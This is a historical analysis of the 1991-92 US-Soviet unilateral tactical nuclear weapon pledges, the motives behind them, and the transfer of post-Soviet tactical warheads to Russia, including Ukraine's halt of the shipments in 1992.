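Much of the strategic part required little sacrifice, because the weapons were already being phased out. Bush took all strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was due to scrap under START, and promised to scrap the missiles faster once the treaty was in force. He also cancelled two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, although the Senate had voted earlier that month against funding all three. Gorbachev took his own bombers and 503 missiles off alert, confined the rail-mobile missiles to their bases and suspended nuclear testing for a year. According to a CIA assessment of 31 October, quoted by Greenewald (2018) in *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, his figures included missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated. He promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the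 START limit of 6,000, but Koch thinks the Soviet Union could not have sustained 6,000 anyway. On 28 January Bush stopped B-2 bomber production at 20 aircraft and ended production of the Peacekeeper missile, advanced cruise missiles and a new submarine missile warhead. Yeltsin ended production of two types of bomber and of long-range cruise missiles, and set a goal of reaching the START limit in three years instead of seven.

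### Did Bush promise to cut the bombs in Europe?

Sokov and Potter list a cut of about two-thirds in nuclear gravity bombs among Bush's pledges of 27 September. Koch says that Bush's only measure on air-delivered tactical weapons that day was to cancel the planned European version of the new short-range missile, and that NATO made the decision on bombs in mid-October.

Koch is right. In the speech Bush said that the United States would keep an effective air-delivered nuclear capability in Europe, which he called essential to NATO's security. He announced no reduction in the Air Force's bombs and withdrew only the Navy's, from aircraft carriers and land-based naval aircraft.

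The cut came three weeks later, when NATO's defence ministers met as the Nuclear Planning Group in Taormina, Sicily, on 17 and 18 October. They announced in their communiqué (NATO, 1991) that "in addition to the elimination of ground-launched nuclear systems" the alliance would greatly reduce its air-delivered weapons in Europe, bringing the total cut in its tactical weapons there to roughly 80 per cent. The communiqué gave no figure for the bombs, but the Los Angeles Times' *NATO to Slash A-Weapons 80%* (1991) reported that the ministers "went further" than Bush and halved an inventory of 1,400. The alliance's leaders also credited the Taormina decisions with the 80 per cent cut in a statement NATO published from their Rome meeting in November. Sokov and Potter's list therefore gives the wrong date and size for the cut.

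The newspaper also reported that all 2,100 ground-launched weapons were in Europe, whereas Koch places 400 of them in the United States. NATO's figure of "roughly 80" per cent is consistent with both accounts. The cut was 2,800 weapons out of 3,500, or exactly 80 per cent, if all 2,100 were in Europe, and 2,400 out of 3,100, or 77 per cent, if only 1,700 were there.

By 5 October, when Gorbachev replied, the Americans had not offered to give up any air force bombs, and he left his own in place too. He proposed that both sides move their tactical air forces' nuclear weapons from combat units to central storage. This would have required the United States to remove its bombs from Europe, which neither Washington nor most of its allies would accept.

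At Taormina the ministers put off a decision on the idea. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that moving the bombs would be expensive, and NATO was already building new bunkers for them at several air bases. A senior allied defence official said separate stores would become priority targets in a war. By January NATO had promised to halve its bombs, and Yeltsin promised to destroy half of Russia's air-launched tactical weapons. He may have been matching NATO's decision, although neither side described it as a trade.

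### Acting first and inviting a match

Koch calls the initiatives "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that one side acts on its own, without a treaty, and invites the other to do the same. On 27 September Bush spoke of taking steps "some on our own, some on their own, some together".

Most of the American steps were of the first kind. In July 1990, NATO had called for the removal of nuclear artillery from Europe, but only under an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bush dropped that condition 14 months later, and his government was prepared to carry out all his reductions whatever Moscow did. It needed Soviet consent only for joint steps, such as talks on missile defence and on the safe storage, transport and dismantling of warheads, and an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

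If Bush had made a conditional offer, Moscow could have held up the American withdrawal by haggling over terms, and its own withdrawal would have had to wait for the outcome. By moving first, Bush lost the shells and missiles as bargaining chips, but this was a small loss because his military advisers were willing to do without them. Moving first also spared Gorbachev a negotiation in which any cut might have looked like a concession to American demands.

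Gorbachev also made most of his cuts unconditional, but two of his offers depended on an American match. One was the proposal on air force weapons, and the other was to eliminate all naval tactical weapons, including those Bush meant to store. Both were old Soviet proposals, and Koch thinks the leadership probably expected them to fail. Bush accepted neither, though the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) argues that Bush's initiatives took up ideas Gorbachev had put forward years before. Gorbachev also wanted the other nuclear powers to join in, and he wanted all of them to promise jointly never to use nuclear weapons first. Washington rejected the first idea and ignored the second.

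Yeltsin repeated the offer on air force weapons in January. He also proposed that both countries eliminate their long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, stop the combat patrols of their missile submarines, give up new types of air-launched cruise missile and scrap their anti-satellite weapons. The United States turned all of this down. Yeltsin's offer to destroy existing sea-launched cruise missiles was conditional, although Air & Space Forces Magazine lists it among his promises.

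The proposal to ban multiple-warhead missiles got furthest. American officials explained only in private that one purpose was to help remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Every intercontinental missile in both countries carried multiple warheads, so a ban would have gone a long way towards that goal, as Corin notes. Gorbachev did not respond. Bush made a fuller offer in January 1992, and a year later he and Yeltsin signed the START II treaty, which never entered into force. The deep cuts all came from steps that one government had decided to take regardless of the other's response, and none of the reductions that depended on the other side's agreement took effect in the form proposed.

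In his speech of 5 October, Gorbachev proposed a new treaty to halve the two sides' strategic forces and suggested a separate agreement to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. Sokov and Potter write that he also offered to negotiate a binding and verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, which they regret as another missed opportunity. The speech contained no such offer, though Soviet officials may have raised the idea in the talks that followed.

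### What speed cost

The leaders could move so quickly because, unlike with an arms treaty, they needed no vote in the Senate or in a Soviet parliament and did not have to agree on how many weapons each side had. The pledges were political commitments, so either government could drop them without notifying the other, and nothing in them prevented either side from developing new types of tactical weapon.

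Yeltsin's promises to destroy fractions of the stockpile were hard to check because outsiders didn't know how many warheads there were. The fractions come to about 13,400 warheads on Arbatov's estimate of the Soviet stockpile and about 9,300 on the NRDC's. If the NRDC was right, Russia could have destroyed about 4,000 fewer warheads than Arbatov's estimate implied and still have kept the promises.

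Even the United States, the more open side, produced figures that do not match. Corin cites Handler's calculation that Bush's pledge covered 850 Lance warheads, the entire existing arsenal. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the United States had dismantled 1,170 by the end of fiscal year 1997. Some of the extra warheads may have left service before the speech, or the original estimate may have been too low. Bush set no baseline in September 1991 that would settle the matter.

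The pledges also lacked most of the deadlines a treaty would have had. The American team that had arrived in Moscow on 5 October stayed to discuss how each government would carry out its promises. Each government agreed to write periodic reports on its own progress and send them to the other.

There were other ways to check large strategic weapons. The United States left several hundred cut-up B-52 bombers at an air base in Arizona for months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. But satellites could not count artillery shells inside a bunker, or show whether a warhead removed from a ship was in a dismantling plant or in a store beside the harbour.

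## How far did fear of losing custody cause the decisions?

Officials in Washington worried about Soviet warheads, which the United States did not guard and could not move, so Bush could only try to change what Soviet leaders were willing to order. Nobody in Washington thought that anyone was about to steal the 2,100 American shells and missile warheads that he promised to destroy. Gorbachev worried about weapons that his own troops held, so he could act by giving orders, as the General Staff had already done in the Caucasus and the Baltic.

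### Why Washington cut its own weapons

In mid-September, while the Pentagon was drafting the package, Secretary of State James Baker travelled to Russia and Kazakhstan to ask the republics to leave nuclear weapons under central control. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, an analysis from the weekend of the speech, reported that the republics agreed in principle but all wanted a say, and that nobody was sure how this would work. Nazarbayev told Baker that Kazakhstan intended to keep its weapons. Persuasion alone had achieved little, and a treaty would have taken years.

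The United States cut its weapons first, which made a Soviet withdrawal easier to defend in Moscow. The Soviet Union had far more ground-based tactical weapons than the West and had hoped to trade them for cuts in Western nuclear-capable aircraft, according to the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges*, a secret American assessment from November 1991. Giving up the weapons for nothing would have lost the Soviets that bargaining position while American shells and missiles stayed in Europe. Once Bush had ordered those destroyed, Gorbachev could present his own cuts to his generals as a response in kind.

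The American example also helped with the republics. The leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan had made clear that they resented the idea of Russia acquiring all the warheads. A promise to destroy weapons was easier for them to accept than a plain transfer to Russia. The American analysts thought this might be one reason Gorbachev gave up all his nuclear shells and short-range missile warheads instead of only some.

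Arms control experts outside the government saw the same logic at once. In the Los Angeles Times article *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association said that withdrawing American naval weapons might help the Soviets do "what they think themselves they ought to do".

Concern about Soviet custody is clearest in the challenge to Moscow to take matching steps. Cheney's civilian staff added it to the package because they worried about the security of Soviet warheads. The day after the speech, Cheney said the American measures challenged "both the central governments and the republics" to respond with initiatives of their own. The republics could obstruct a nuclear withdrawal, although they had no authority to order one.

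Bush's government was prepared to carry out its reductions whatever Moscow did, which makes sense only if it had its own reasons for doing without the weapons. George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas, two analysts whom Corin cites, therefore go too far when they argue that the point of Bush's initiative was to encourage Soviet cuts, not to announce changes in American forces.

### American reasons unrelated to custody

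The Army's nuclear shells and Lance missiles were meant to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. By 1991 that invasion had become very unlikely, and Soviet troops had pulled back beyond the range of American land-based tactical weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes. German unification made the shells even harder to justify, because a shell fired east from the old border between the two German states would now have landed in a NATO country.

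Powell wrote in his memoir that he was becoming convinced that tactical nuclear weapons "had no place on a battlefield". His Joint Staff had concluded that more accurate conventional weapons made nuclear artillery largely obsolete. Cheney had opposed Powell's plan to scrap the nuclear artillery shells a few months earlier, but by late September he was also saying publicly that short-range nuclear weapons no longer had any military value.

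Some analysts dispute the view that the United States gave up nothing useful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) published Matthew Costlow's study of the initiatives as one of three cases of what it called the "pernicious effects" of arms control on extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. In 1991, however, NATO governments welcomed the removal of the ground-launched and naval weapons.

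The weapons at sea had caused political trouble for years. New Zealand had closed its ports to the US Navy because the Navy would not confirm or deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons. Japan officially demanded that American ships leave them behind before entering its harbours, but hundreds had entered without declaring what they carried. Putting the weapons ashore removed most of the cause of these disputes.

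South Korea may have been another consideration. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1991), a US government collection of translated press reports, includes an October statement by a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman that North Korea wanted the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from the South. The two Koreas were about to discuss the North's proposal for a nuclear-free zone on the peninsula. A worldwide order to withdraw nuclear shells let Washington remove them from South Korea without making a separate concession to the North. That would help explain why the order covered Asia as well as Europe, but there is little sign that Korea determined its timing.

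Bush also had to get his defence budget through Congress. Edward Warner, a Soviet specialist at the RAND Corporation, told the Los Angeles Times that the president did want to respond to events in the Soviet Union, but that his defence budget was "taking a pounding". He noted that Bush had used the speech to promote his two most expensive programmes, the B-2 bomber and missile defence. Giving up weapons the services no longer wanted made it easier to argue for the programmes they still wanted.

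Earlier Soviet proposals gave Bush reason to expect a good reception. At the Malta summit in December 1989, Gorbachev had suggested removing tactical nuclear weapons from the two navies, an idea the US Navy had long resisted. Earlier in September 1991, Shaposhnikov, by then the Soviet defence minister, had proposed a ban on all tactical nuclear weapons when Baker visited him. These proposals do not explain, however, why the United States accepted in 1991 what it had turned down in 1989.

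### What changed between spring and September 1991

In the spring of 1991 Powell recommended scrapping the nuclear artillery shells, but Cheney, his policy staff and the Army refused. In September the president ordered a much larger withdrawal. Comparing the two decisions helps separate the long-standing reasons from the new ones.

Most of the reasons in the previous section already applied in the spring of 1991. Germany had been one country for about six months, the Warsaw Pact had stopped working as a military alliance, and the Gulf War had just shown what precision weapons could do. NATO had been calling for negotiations to remove nuclear artillery since July 1990. The dispute over ships in New Zealand was years old, and so was Scowcroft's dislike of nuclear cruise missiles at sea. These reasons persuaded the chairman of the Joint Chiefs but not his civilian superiors.

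The August coup was by far the largest of several changes over the summer. Bush and Gorbachev had already signed START on 31 July, so new American cuts could no longer upset those negotiations. In September the Senate voted against funding several new missiles.

The coup raised the question of who controlled the Soviet arsenal. According to Corin, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces during it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union's near-disintegration after the coup had convinced Bush and his advisers to act quickly, before any Soviet warheads fell into the wrong hands. One official called the scattered artillery shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen".

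But the coup also changed things unrelated to the custody of warheads. For its first 24 hours, American officials considered the possibility that a hostile Soviet government would return. The coup's failure discredited the hardliners and made a Soviet attack even less likely. The coup also showed that Gorbachev might not last, which gave Bush a reason to get as much disarmament as he could while a friendly leader was in power. The National Security Archive emphasizes this last motive most. A senior official similarly told reporters that the president wanted to "take advantage of a historic opportunity" to cut nuclear weapons, increase stability and reduce the risk of war.

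The comparison therefore shows that the coup determined the timing, but not how much of the coup's effect came from fear of losing custody. Another clue is that, according to the Los Angeles Times, the first plan Cheney brought to the White House would have removed nuclear weapons only from the fleet. Bush rejected it and asked for one covering all tactical weapons, which Cheney delivered on 16 September.

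If this account is accurate, the coup had not yet persuaded Cheney to give up the Army's shells, the part of Powell's proposal he had opposed in the spring. The president's demand added the ground-launched weapons, whose Soviet counterparts were the most widely scattered across the republics. That is consistent with worry about custody. But his advisers explained the rejection differently to the newspaper, saying Bush wanted something dramatic that would show him leading the "disarmament parade". The newspaper also reported that he wanted rapid action on short-range weapons because they could serve as weapons of terror. Worry about custody and the wish to be seen leading probably both contributed to his order.

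### Moscow's reasons

The American analysts who assessed Gorbachev's reply in November thought he was probably motivated less by military considerations than by the need to respond generously to Bush and to deal with growing concern about tactical warheads in the republics. They judged that nuclear security had become a top priority for the Soviet leadership before Bush spoke. Even if Bush had said nothing, they wrote, Moscow would almost certainly have raised the prospect of talks with the United States on tactical weapons, as one more argument for keeping them under central control.

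This last point shows that Moscow's fear was partly about its own political survival. The union government was losing its powers to the republics, but foreign governments still wanted a single authority to be responsible for nuclear weapons. Gorbachev could therefore use American concern about custody to defend his position at home. Concern for the warheads and concern for the union both favored the same policy, so the policy does not show which mattered more to him.

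The Chinese weekly *Liaowang* reached a similar view in an October article that JPRS translated. Its author thought it very difficult to guarantee that 15,000 to 20,000 scattered warheads would stay out of the hands of local leaders, and believed that Moscow shared Washington's worry. The author also gave two other motives for Moscow: Gorbachev needed to attract attention at home and abroad after losing prestige in August, and the Soviet Union, in economic crisis, wanted to save money on its arsenal.

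The wish for prestige helps explain why Gorbachev replied within eight days and on television. Saving money is a less convincing reason for haste. Guarding and maintaining fewer warheads would eventually have cost less, but dismantling thousands of them was slow, technical work. The American analysts expected this to take at least several years and thought Moscow would ask for technical and perhaps financial help.

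Soviet tactical weapons had also lost much of their purpose. Military planners had assigned them to large offensives deep into Western Europe, which made little sense after the Soviet army left Eastern Europe. Since the mid-1980s Soviet officers had claimed that new conventional weapons could be as destructive as battlefield nuclear ones while causing less damage to the surroundings and carrying less risk of escalation. Alexei Arbatov, the Russian parliamentarian, said in 1999 that the weapons covered by the pledges would have become obsolete and been sent for dismantling anyway.

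Arbatov may be right about the total, but obsolescence cannot explain the hurry. A warhead that the army meant to retire in 1996 still had to be kept secure when Ukraine became independent in 1991, and it might have had poorer locks because of its age.

The strongest evidence that custody mattered to Moscow comes from before the exchange of pledges. In 1990 the General Staff secretly began removing tactical warheads from restless republics, though this resulted in poor records and overcrowded stores. The removals could not have been meant to win prestige, because the public did not know about them, and there was no American offer to match. Moving warheads from one store to another also saved little money.

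Moscow's public statements are less useful evidence. Gorbachev insisted that the weapons were under control. In October Vitaly Shlykov, a deputy defence minister of the Russian republic, said that weapons outside Russia were not under firm central control. Each man had an interest in what he claimed. Gorbachev was defending the union, and Shlykov had just returned from Washington, where he had discussed a joint missile defence against weapons in the republics.

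### Which parts of the package does the fear explain?

If fear that the Soviets would lose custody of their weapons had shaped the whole American package, the package should have focused on weapons whose Soviet equivalents were easy to steal or likely to end up in another country. The table compares the main American measures with that expectation.

| American measure | Connection with Soviet custody | Other reasons |
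|---|---|---|
| Destroying nuclear shells and Lance warheads | Close: the Soviet equivalents made up most tactical warheads outside Russia | Little military value; trouble and expense |
| Removing tactical weapons from the Navy | Partial: most Soviet ships were based in Russia, but a captain might act alone | Port disputes; older ideas of Scowcroft and Gorbachev |
| Keeping the Air Force's bombs in Europe | None: it left Soviet air force bombs in place | NATO's wish for a nuclear presence |
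| Taking bombers off alert | Indirect: it might encourage Moscow to keep its mobile missiles in their garages | Lower risk of a Soviet attack |
| Cancelling new missiles | Slight | Cost; opposition in the Senate |
| Proposing to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads | Close for Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but these were strategic weapons | A belief that such missiles were destabilising |
| Proposing talks on missile defence | Partial: a defence could stop an unauthorised launch | Support for an existing American programme |
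| Proposing talks on storing, moving and dismantling warheads safely | Direct | Few |

The shells and short-range missiles fit the expectation best. The November assessment concluded that destroying the Soviet ones would remove most of the tactical warheads in the non-Russian republics. It counted roughly 4,000 to 9,000 shells, short-range missile warheads and mines in total, more than half of the Soviet tactical stockpile as estimated at the time.

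Fear of losing custody explains the naval measures less well. Of the 224 Soviet submarines that the assessment counted as able to use tactical nuclear weapons, 198 were in Russia, as were 120 of the 158 surface ships. The fleet was therefore a small part of the danger that another republic would take over the weapons on its soil. The Los Angeles Times pointed to a different danger, that individual Soviet commanders could launch the missiles aboard their ships. But New Zealand, Japan and Scowcroft had all objected to American nuclear weapons at sea well before this concern about Soviet commanders arose.

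Air force bombs show most clearly that fear of losing custody had limited influence on Bush's decisions. The assessment estimated that Soviet tactical air forces had 2,000 to 3,500 warheads, about a quarter of the tactical stockpile, and that the largest concentrations of their aircraft outside Russia were in Ukraine and Belarus. Gorbachev's conditional offer to store these warheads would have removed more weapons from bases where a new government might seize them, but Bush would not take American bombs out of Europe in return. He was willing to give up shells and missiles that his military advisers no longer wanted, but fear that the Soviets would lose custody of their warheads was not enough to make him give up weapons that he and his allies still valued.

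Fear of losing custody and an older policy both favoured missile defence. The administration had wanted such defences before the coup, and the coup gave it a better argument for them. On 15 October the White House urged Congress to fund the programme, saying that it wanted defences against "accidental, unauthorized or third country launches".

### Cheney and Scowcroft on the break-up

The men who carried out the policy did not all want the Soviet Union to stay together. At the National Security Council meeting on 5 September, where Bush asked for new proposals, Cheney argued that "the voluntary breakup of the Soviet Union is in our interest". He thought a divided enemy would be less of a threat. Baker reminded him of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia.

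Cheney wanted the Soviet Union to break up, although a break-up was the most likely way for control of its warheads to be lost. This suggests that losing control of them was not his greatest fear. After the speech he said that the danger of an unauthorised launch or seizure was "relatively small today" and that he could not be sure about arrangements in two or three years. He seems to have considered loose warheads a manageable risk of a break-up that he wanted for other reasons. If so, asking Moscow to withdraw the weapons beforehand was a way to reduce that risk. He sounded more worried on 15 December, when the break-up was nearly complete and he suggested on television that 250 warheads might escape control.

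Scowcroft went further in the memoir he later wrote with Bush. He had seen "positive benefit" in dividing command of Soviet strategic weapons among several republics, because it might reduce the size of an attack on the United States. He thought this "well worth the deterioration of unified control". The National Security Archive finds the remark shocking. His reasoning applies only to strategic missiles, however. If four governments each controlled some of them, it would be harder for one government to fire them all at the United States. Dividing control of artillery shells, which could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, would only have increased the number of people who might lose or sell one.

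Scowcroft's memorandum to Bush on the day of the meeting, *Developments in the USSR* (Scowcroft, 1991), was more cautious. He told the president that an army under central operational control made the most sense and would reassure the outside world. He warned that separate republican armies could repeat "Yugoslavia's tragic course". He expected Soviet defence spending to fall dramatically and the new leaders to favour deep arms cuts. He did not mention the custody of warheads. His subject was Soviet politics and economics, so the omission proves little, but it suggests that custody was not yet the main theme of the advice reaching Bush.

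Fear of losing custody was stronger among some officials than others. Baker raised it with the republics, and Cheney's staff wrote it into the challenge to Moscow, but Cheney himself and Scowcroft both saw advantages in developments that would make control harder. After the speech, officials told the Los Angeles Times that Bush had acted quickly to keep Soviet warheads out of the wrong hands. That was a real motive, but it was also the most favourable way to explain a sudden change of policy.

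### A cause in Moscow, a trigger in Washington

Fear of losing custody was a cause in its own right for the Soviet leadership. It led the General Staff to move warheads before the American offer, and it helps explain why Gorbachev gave up all his ground-launched weapons when he had previously wanted something in return. Bush's speech gave him a way to withdraw weapons publicly and on a much larger scale.

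Fear that Moscow would lose custody of its nuclear weapons helps explain why Bush acted in September 1991, why he did not wait for negotiations, and why he pressed Moscow to follow. It explains much less about which American weapons he gave up. He mainly chose weapons that had lost their military value or become a political burden, and officials had already identified most of these during years of internal debate.

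Without the coup, the American shells would probably still have left Europe, because Powell wanted to scrap them and NATO expected talks on short-range weapons to begin that autumn. But those talks would barely have started when the Soviet Union broke up in December, and any agreement on the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would then have needed consent from three new governments.

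## How were the weapons collected, and were any lost?

When Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, the army had been sending tactical warheads to Russia for months. The new governments of the republics that still held them had formally agreed to the transfers only four days earlier.

### The deadline of 1 July 1992

The Alma-Ata agreement of 21 December set 1 July 1992 as the deadline for sending the weapons to Russia, which was to dismantle them "under joint supervision" (quoted in Budjeryn, 2022, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*). On 30 December the Commonwealth's members signed a second agreement in Minsk, which put the whole nuclear arsenal under a joint command. It also required Ukraine's tactical weapons to be destroyed by 1 July, according to Skootsky's summary (1995, *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*). That date was realistic only for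 moving the weapons, since American analysts expected dismantling the Soviet weapons to take at least several years.

Ukraine's leaders had asked from the start for the weapons to be destroyed. In September 1991 Leonid Kravchuk, then chairman of the Ukrainian parliament and president from December, said that Ukraine opposed transferring nuclear weapons from one republic to another. Popadiuk (1996), the first American ambassador to Kyiv, writes in *American-Ukrainian Nuclear Relations* that Kravchuk wanted to destroy them in Ukraine. On 31 October the foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, asked for "full guarantees" that nobody would use the weapons before they were destroyed. But the plants that took warheads apart were in Russia, so the weapons had to go there first.

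Russia's promise to destroy the warheads made the transfer easier for Ukraine to accept. While the shells were in Ukrainian depots, Ukraine could not use them without Russian help, and Russia could not easily use them against Ukraine. If Russia took the shells and kept them, Ukraine would have armed the neighbour it feared most. Destroying them would leave neither country with the shells, and Kravchuk could tell his parliament that he had contributed to disarmament instead of surrendering property to Moscow.

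The pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave Ukraine only part of this assurance, because they let Russia keep many of its air-defence, air force and naval weapons. Skootsky lists gravity bombs, anti-aircraft weapons, torpedoes and cruise missiles among Ukraine's tactical weapons. Russia had promised the other republics to dismantle all of these, but had not promised Washington the same. Ukrainian officials therefore had good reason to ask what happened to the warheads after they crossed the border.

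### Kazakhstan and Belarus

The army removed the tactical weapons from Kazakhstan first. All of them had left by January 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. On 27 February General Sergei Zelentsov, who ran the transfers at the Russian defence ministry, said that tactical warheads remained only in Ukraine and Belarus. He wanted to finish by May, two months early.

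Belarus gave up its weapons in the spring of 1992 and asked for nothing in return. Budjeryn puts their number at more than 100. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had contaminated about a fifth of the republic, and in 1990 its parliament had declared that it wanted to make Belarus a nuclear-free zone. Still, on 14 March the acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, complained that he had little information about where or how Russia was destroying the warheads. The last tactical weapons had left Belarus by the end of May at the latest.

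The strategic weapons took years longer. The last of them left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996.

### Kravchuk halts the shipments

On 6 February 1992 Kravchuk said that about half of the 2,200 tactical weapons in Ukraine had gone to Russia. He assured Bush by telephone on 27 February that Ukraine would meet its commitment to withdraw them all, but on 12 March he announced that he had suspended the transfers. By then about 57 per cent of the weapons had left, according to Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT* (2016).

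Kravchuk said he halted the transfers because Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the weapons. His government also worried that they might end up in the wrong hands. At a press conference in April, he defended the halt as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons, arguing that moving warheads between countries did not reduce the number in the world.

Budjeryn accepts that the worry about destruction may have been valid but thinks the halt was also a way to assert Ukrainian control over all military bases in the country. The Commonwealth's joint command, which Ukrainian leaders considered a front for Russia, still claimed many of those bases. Officers had to choose between two oaths. On 13 February, crews had flown six Su-24M bombers from a Ukrainian air base to Russia and never returned them. Kravchuk told Yeltsin that officers of the division had planned this.

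The most serious dispute was over the Black Sea Fleet, based in Crimea. In early April the Russian vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, visited Sevastopol and told the sailors that the fleet would always be Russian. On 5 April Kravchuk ordered officials to create a Ukrainian navy from the fleet, and two days later Yeltsin put the fleet under Russian jurisdiction. On 9 April the Ukrainian parliament backed the halt in nuclear transfers until an "international mechanism" with Ukrainian participation could confirm that Russia was dismantling the warheads. During the debate Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander, argued that Ukraine should keep at least 46 of its strategic missiles as a deterrent, and the deputies gave him an ovation.

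Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukrainian military intelligence in the 1990s, described another source of opposition in an interview with the broadcaster RFE/RL. He said he had ordered a review of the transfers, and the report recommended cancelling them. He saw Yevhen Marchuk, the head of the security service, put it in a folder to take to President Kravchuk. The removals then stopped for two weeks and resumed without anyone telling him why. Skipalskiy thought tactical weapons would have been a useful deterrent because they were simple to store. He was speaking more than 30 years later, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and he remembered a shorter halt than the month or so between Kravchuk's announcement and the agreement that ended the dispute. The report may have influenced Kravchuk, but Skipalskiy did not know what he thought of it.

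The American government was alarmed, and Baker warned that it would be difficult to give the former Soviet republics economic aid if they broke their nuclear commitments. But the administration did little to back up the warning. On 8 April, with the transfers still suspended, it certified to Congress that Ukraine was eligible for American help in dismantling its weapons. Popadiuk writes that officials preparing for Kravchuk's visit to Washington in May never discussed tying economic aid to the nuclear issue.

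Kravchuk and Yeltsin settled the dispute in April. Budjeryn dates their agreement to 11 April, while Popadiuk and Skootsky date it to 16 April. The agreement set out a procedure for removing the weapons, created a joint commission to monitor their transfer and dismantling, and gave Ukraine the right to send observers to the dismantling sites in Russia.

The last tactical weapons left Ukraine on 5 May. Kravchuk was in Washington when the Russian government announced this on 6 May, and he learned of it from reporters' questions at a press conference. JPRS (1992) includes a headline from the same day about an official who "cannot confirm" the news. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Ivan Bizhan, confirmed it two days later.

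Kravchuk's surprise raises the question of whether he could ever have stopped the shipments. Budjeryn doubts it. She suggests that the army may already have planned a pause in March, and that Kravchuk was really threatening to obstruct the resumption. Zelentsov's timetable supports her. He had said in February that the army would finish in May, and it did, so the halt delayed the Russians little or not at all. But if Kravchuk had no power over the transfers, it is hard to see why Yeltsin negotiated with him and agreed to observers. Kravchuk could probably have made the removals slower and more dangerous, for example by sending troops to block a railway. That would have given Yeltsin a reason to make concessions, even if Ukraine could not have kept the weapons.

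### Could Ukrainian observers watch the destruction?

Skipalskiy says Russia did not honour the agreement. According to him, the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building, told them it was the processing facility and let nobody inside, so no Ukrainian saw a warhead being destroyed. He does not claim to have been one of the observers.

If he is right, Ukraine did not get the assurance Kravchuk had stopped the shipments to obtain. But that would not prove that Russia kept the warheads. The inside of a warhead reveals its design, so a nuclear power has a reason to keep foreigners out of the workshop even when it is taking weapons apart. Watching a sealed container go into a building and an empty one come out also proves very little. To verify the dismantling, observers would have needed to record each warhead's serial number in Ukraine, find the same number at the Russian plant and follow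 the parts afterward.

Verification mattered less once the last tactical warhead had left Ukraine. In March, Kravchuk could still threaten to withhold more than two-fifths of the tactical weapons until Russia showed what it had done with the others, but after 5 May he had none left. The experience made him and his parliament more determined to gain some control over the strategic missiles still in Ukraine, and negotiations over those took much longer.

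### Thousands of warheads on the move

Kravchuk's figures give a rough idea of how fast the crews worked. If Ukraine had 2,200 tactical weapons, about 1,100 had gone by 6 February and 1,250 by 12 March, a rate of four or five a day between those dates. The remaining 950 would then have left between the April agreement and 5 May, at 40 to 50 a day. The figures are too approximate to prove a tenfold increase, and some weapons may have moved during the supposed halt, but they fit Skipalskiy's recollection that Russian crews worked "fast and around the clock".

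Moving the warheads quickly shortened their time in a country whose soldiers were changing allegiance, but it also made mistakes more likely. A warhead in a bunker has guards, fences and a ledger entry. To move it, a crew had to take it out, check its number, load it onto a truck, drive it to a railway or airfield, and hand it over again at a store in Russia. At each handover, someone could record the wrong number or a thief could reach the weapon. The officer who released a warhead and the one who received it might have sworn loyalty to different states.

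Local opposition added to the danger. Skipalskiy recalled that civilian officials objected to the removals in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large storage base, and that a similar confrontation took place at Sambir in western Ukraine. Elsewhere, looters had stripped some bases under the Commonwealth's command and sold the property. In April, a deputy told the Ukrainian parliament that anti-aircraft missiles had disappeared from one of these bases. He did not say the missiles were nuclear, but the thefts showed that guards in Ukraine could no longer protect every military store.

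Whether moving a warhead reduces the risk of losing it depends on how long it would otherwise stay where it is. If, for illustration, a day in transit is 50 times as dangerous as a day in the depot, a four-day journey carries as much risk as 200 days in the depot. Moving the warhead would be a bad idea if the depot were going to remain secure and the army planned to close it in six months anyway. It would be a good idea if the warhead would otherwise stay for years, or if the guards were about to lose their pay or change sides. Ukraine in early 1992 was much closer to the conditions that favored moving the warheads.

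Moving the weapons to Russia removed the danger that another republic would seize them, but insiders could still steal them. Russia had its own economic crisis, and some of its storage sites already held more warheads than they should. In July 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, told Yeltsin that the staff of Russia's two nuclear weapons design centres had not received that month's salaries, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

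### What Nunn-Lugar paid for

Harahan writes in *With Courage and Persistence* that the Nunn-Lugar programme covered chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. A Harvard University report did much to shape the concern of Nunn and his co-sponsor, Senator Richard Lugar. The Senate passed their bill by 88 votes to 8 in November 1991, and Bush signed it on 12 December. It allowed the Defense Department to spend $400 million, but only from funds that Congress had already given it for other purposes.

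In June 1992 the United States and Russia agreed on the first American purchases for Russia: armoured blankets, equipment for responding to nuclear accidents, and containers for the uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads. In August they added kits for converting the railway wagons that carried warheads and nuclear material, and money to design a store for the material. Britain had already offered armoured vehicles and 250 transport containers in March.

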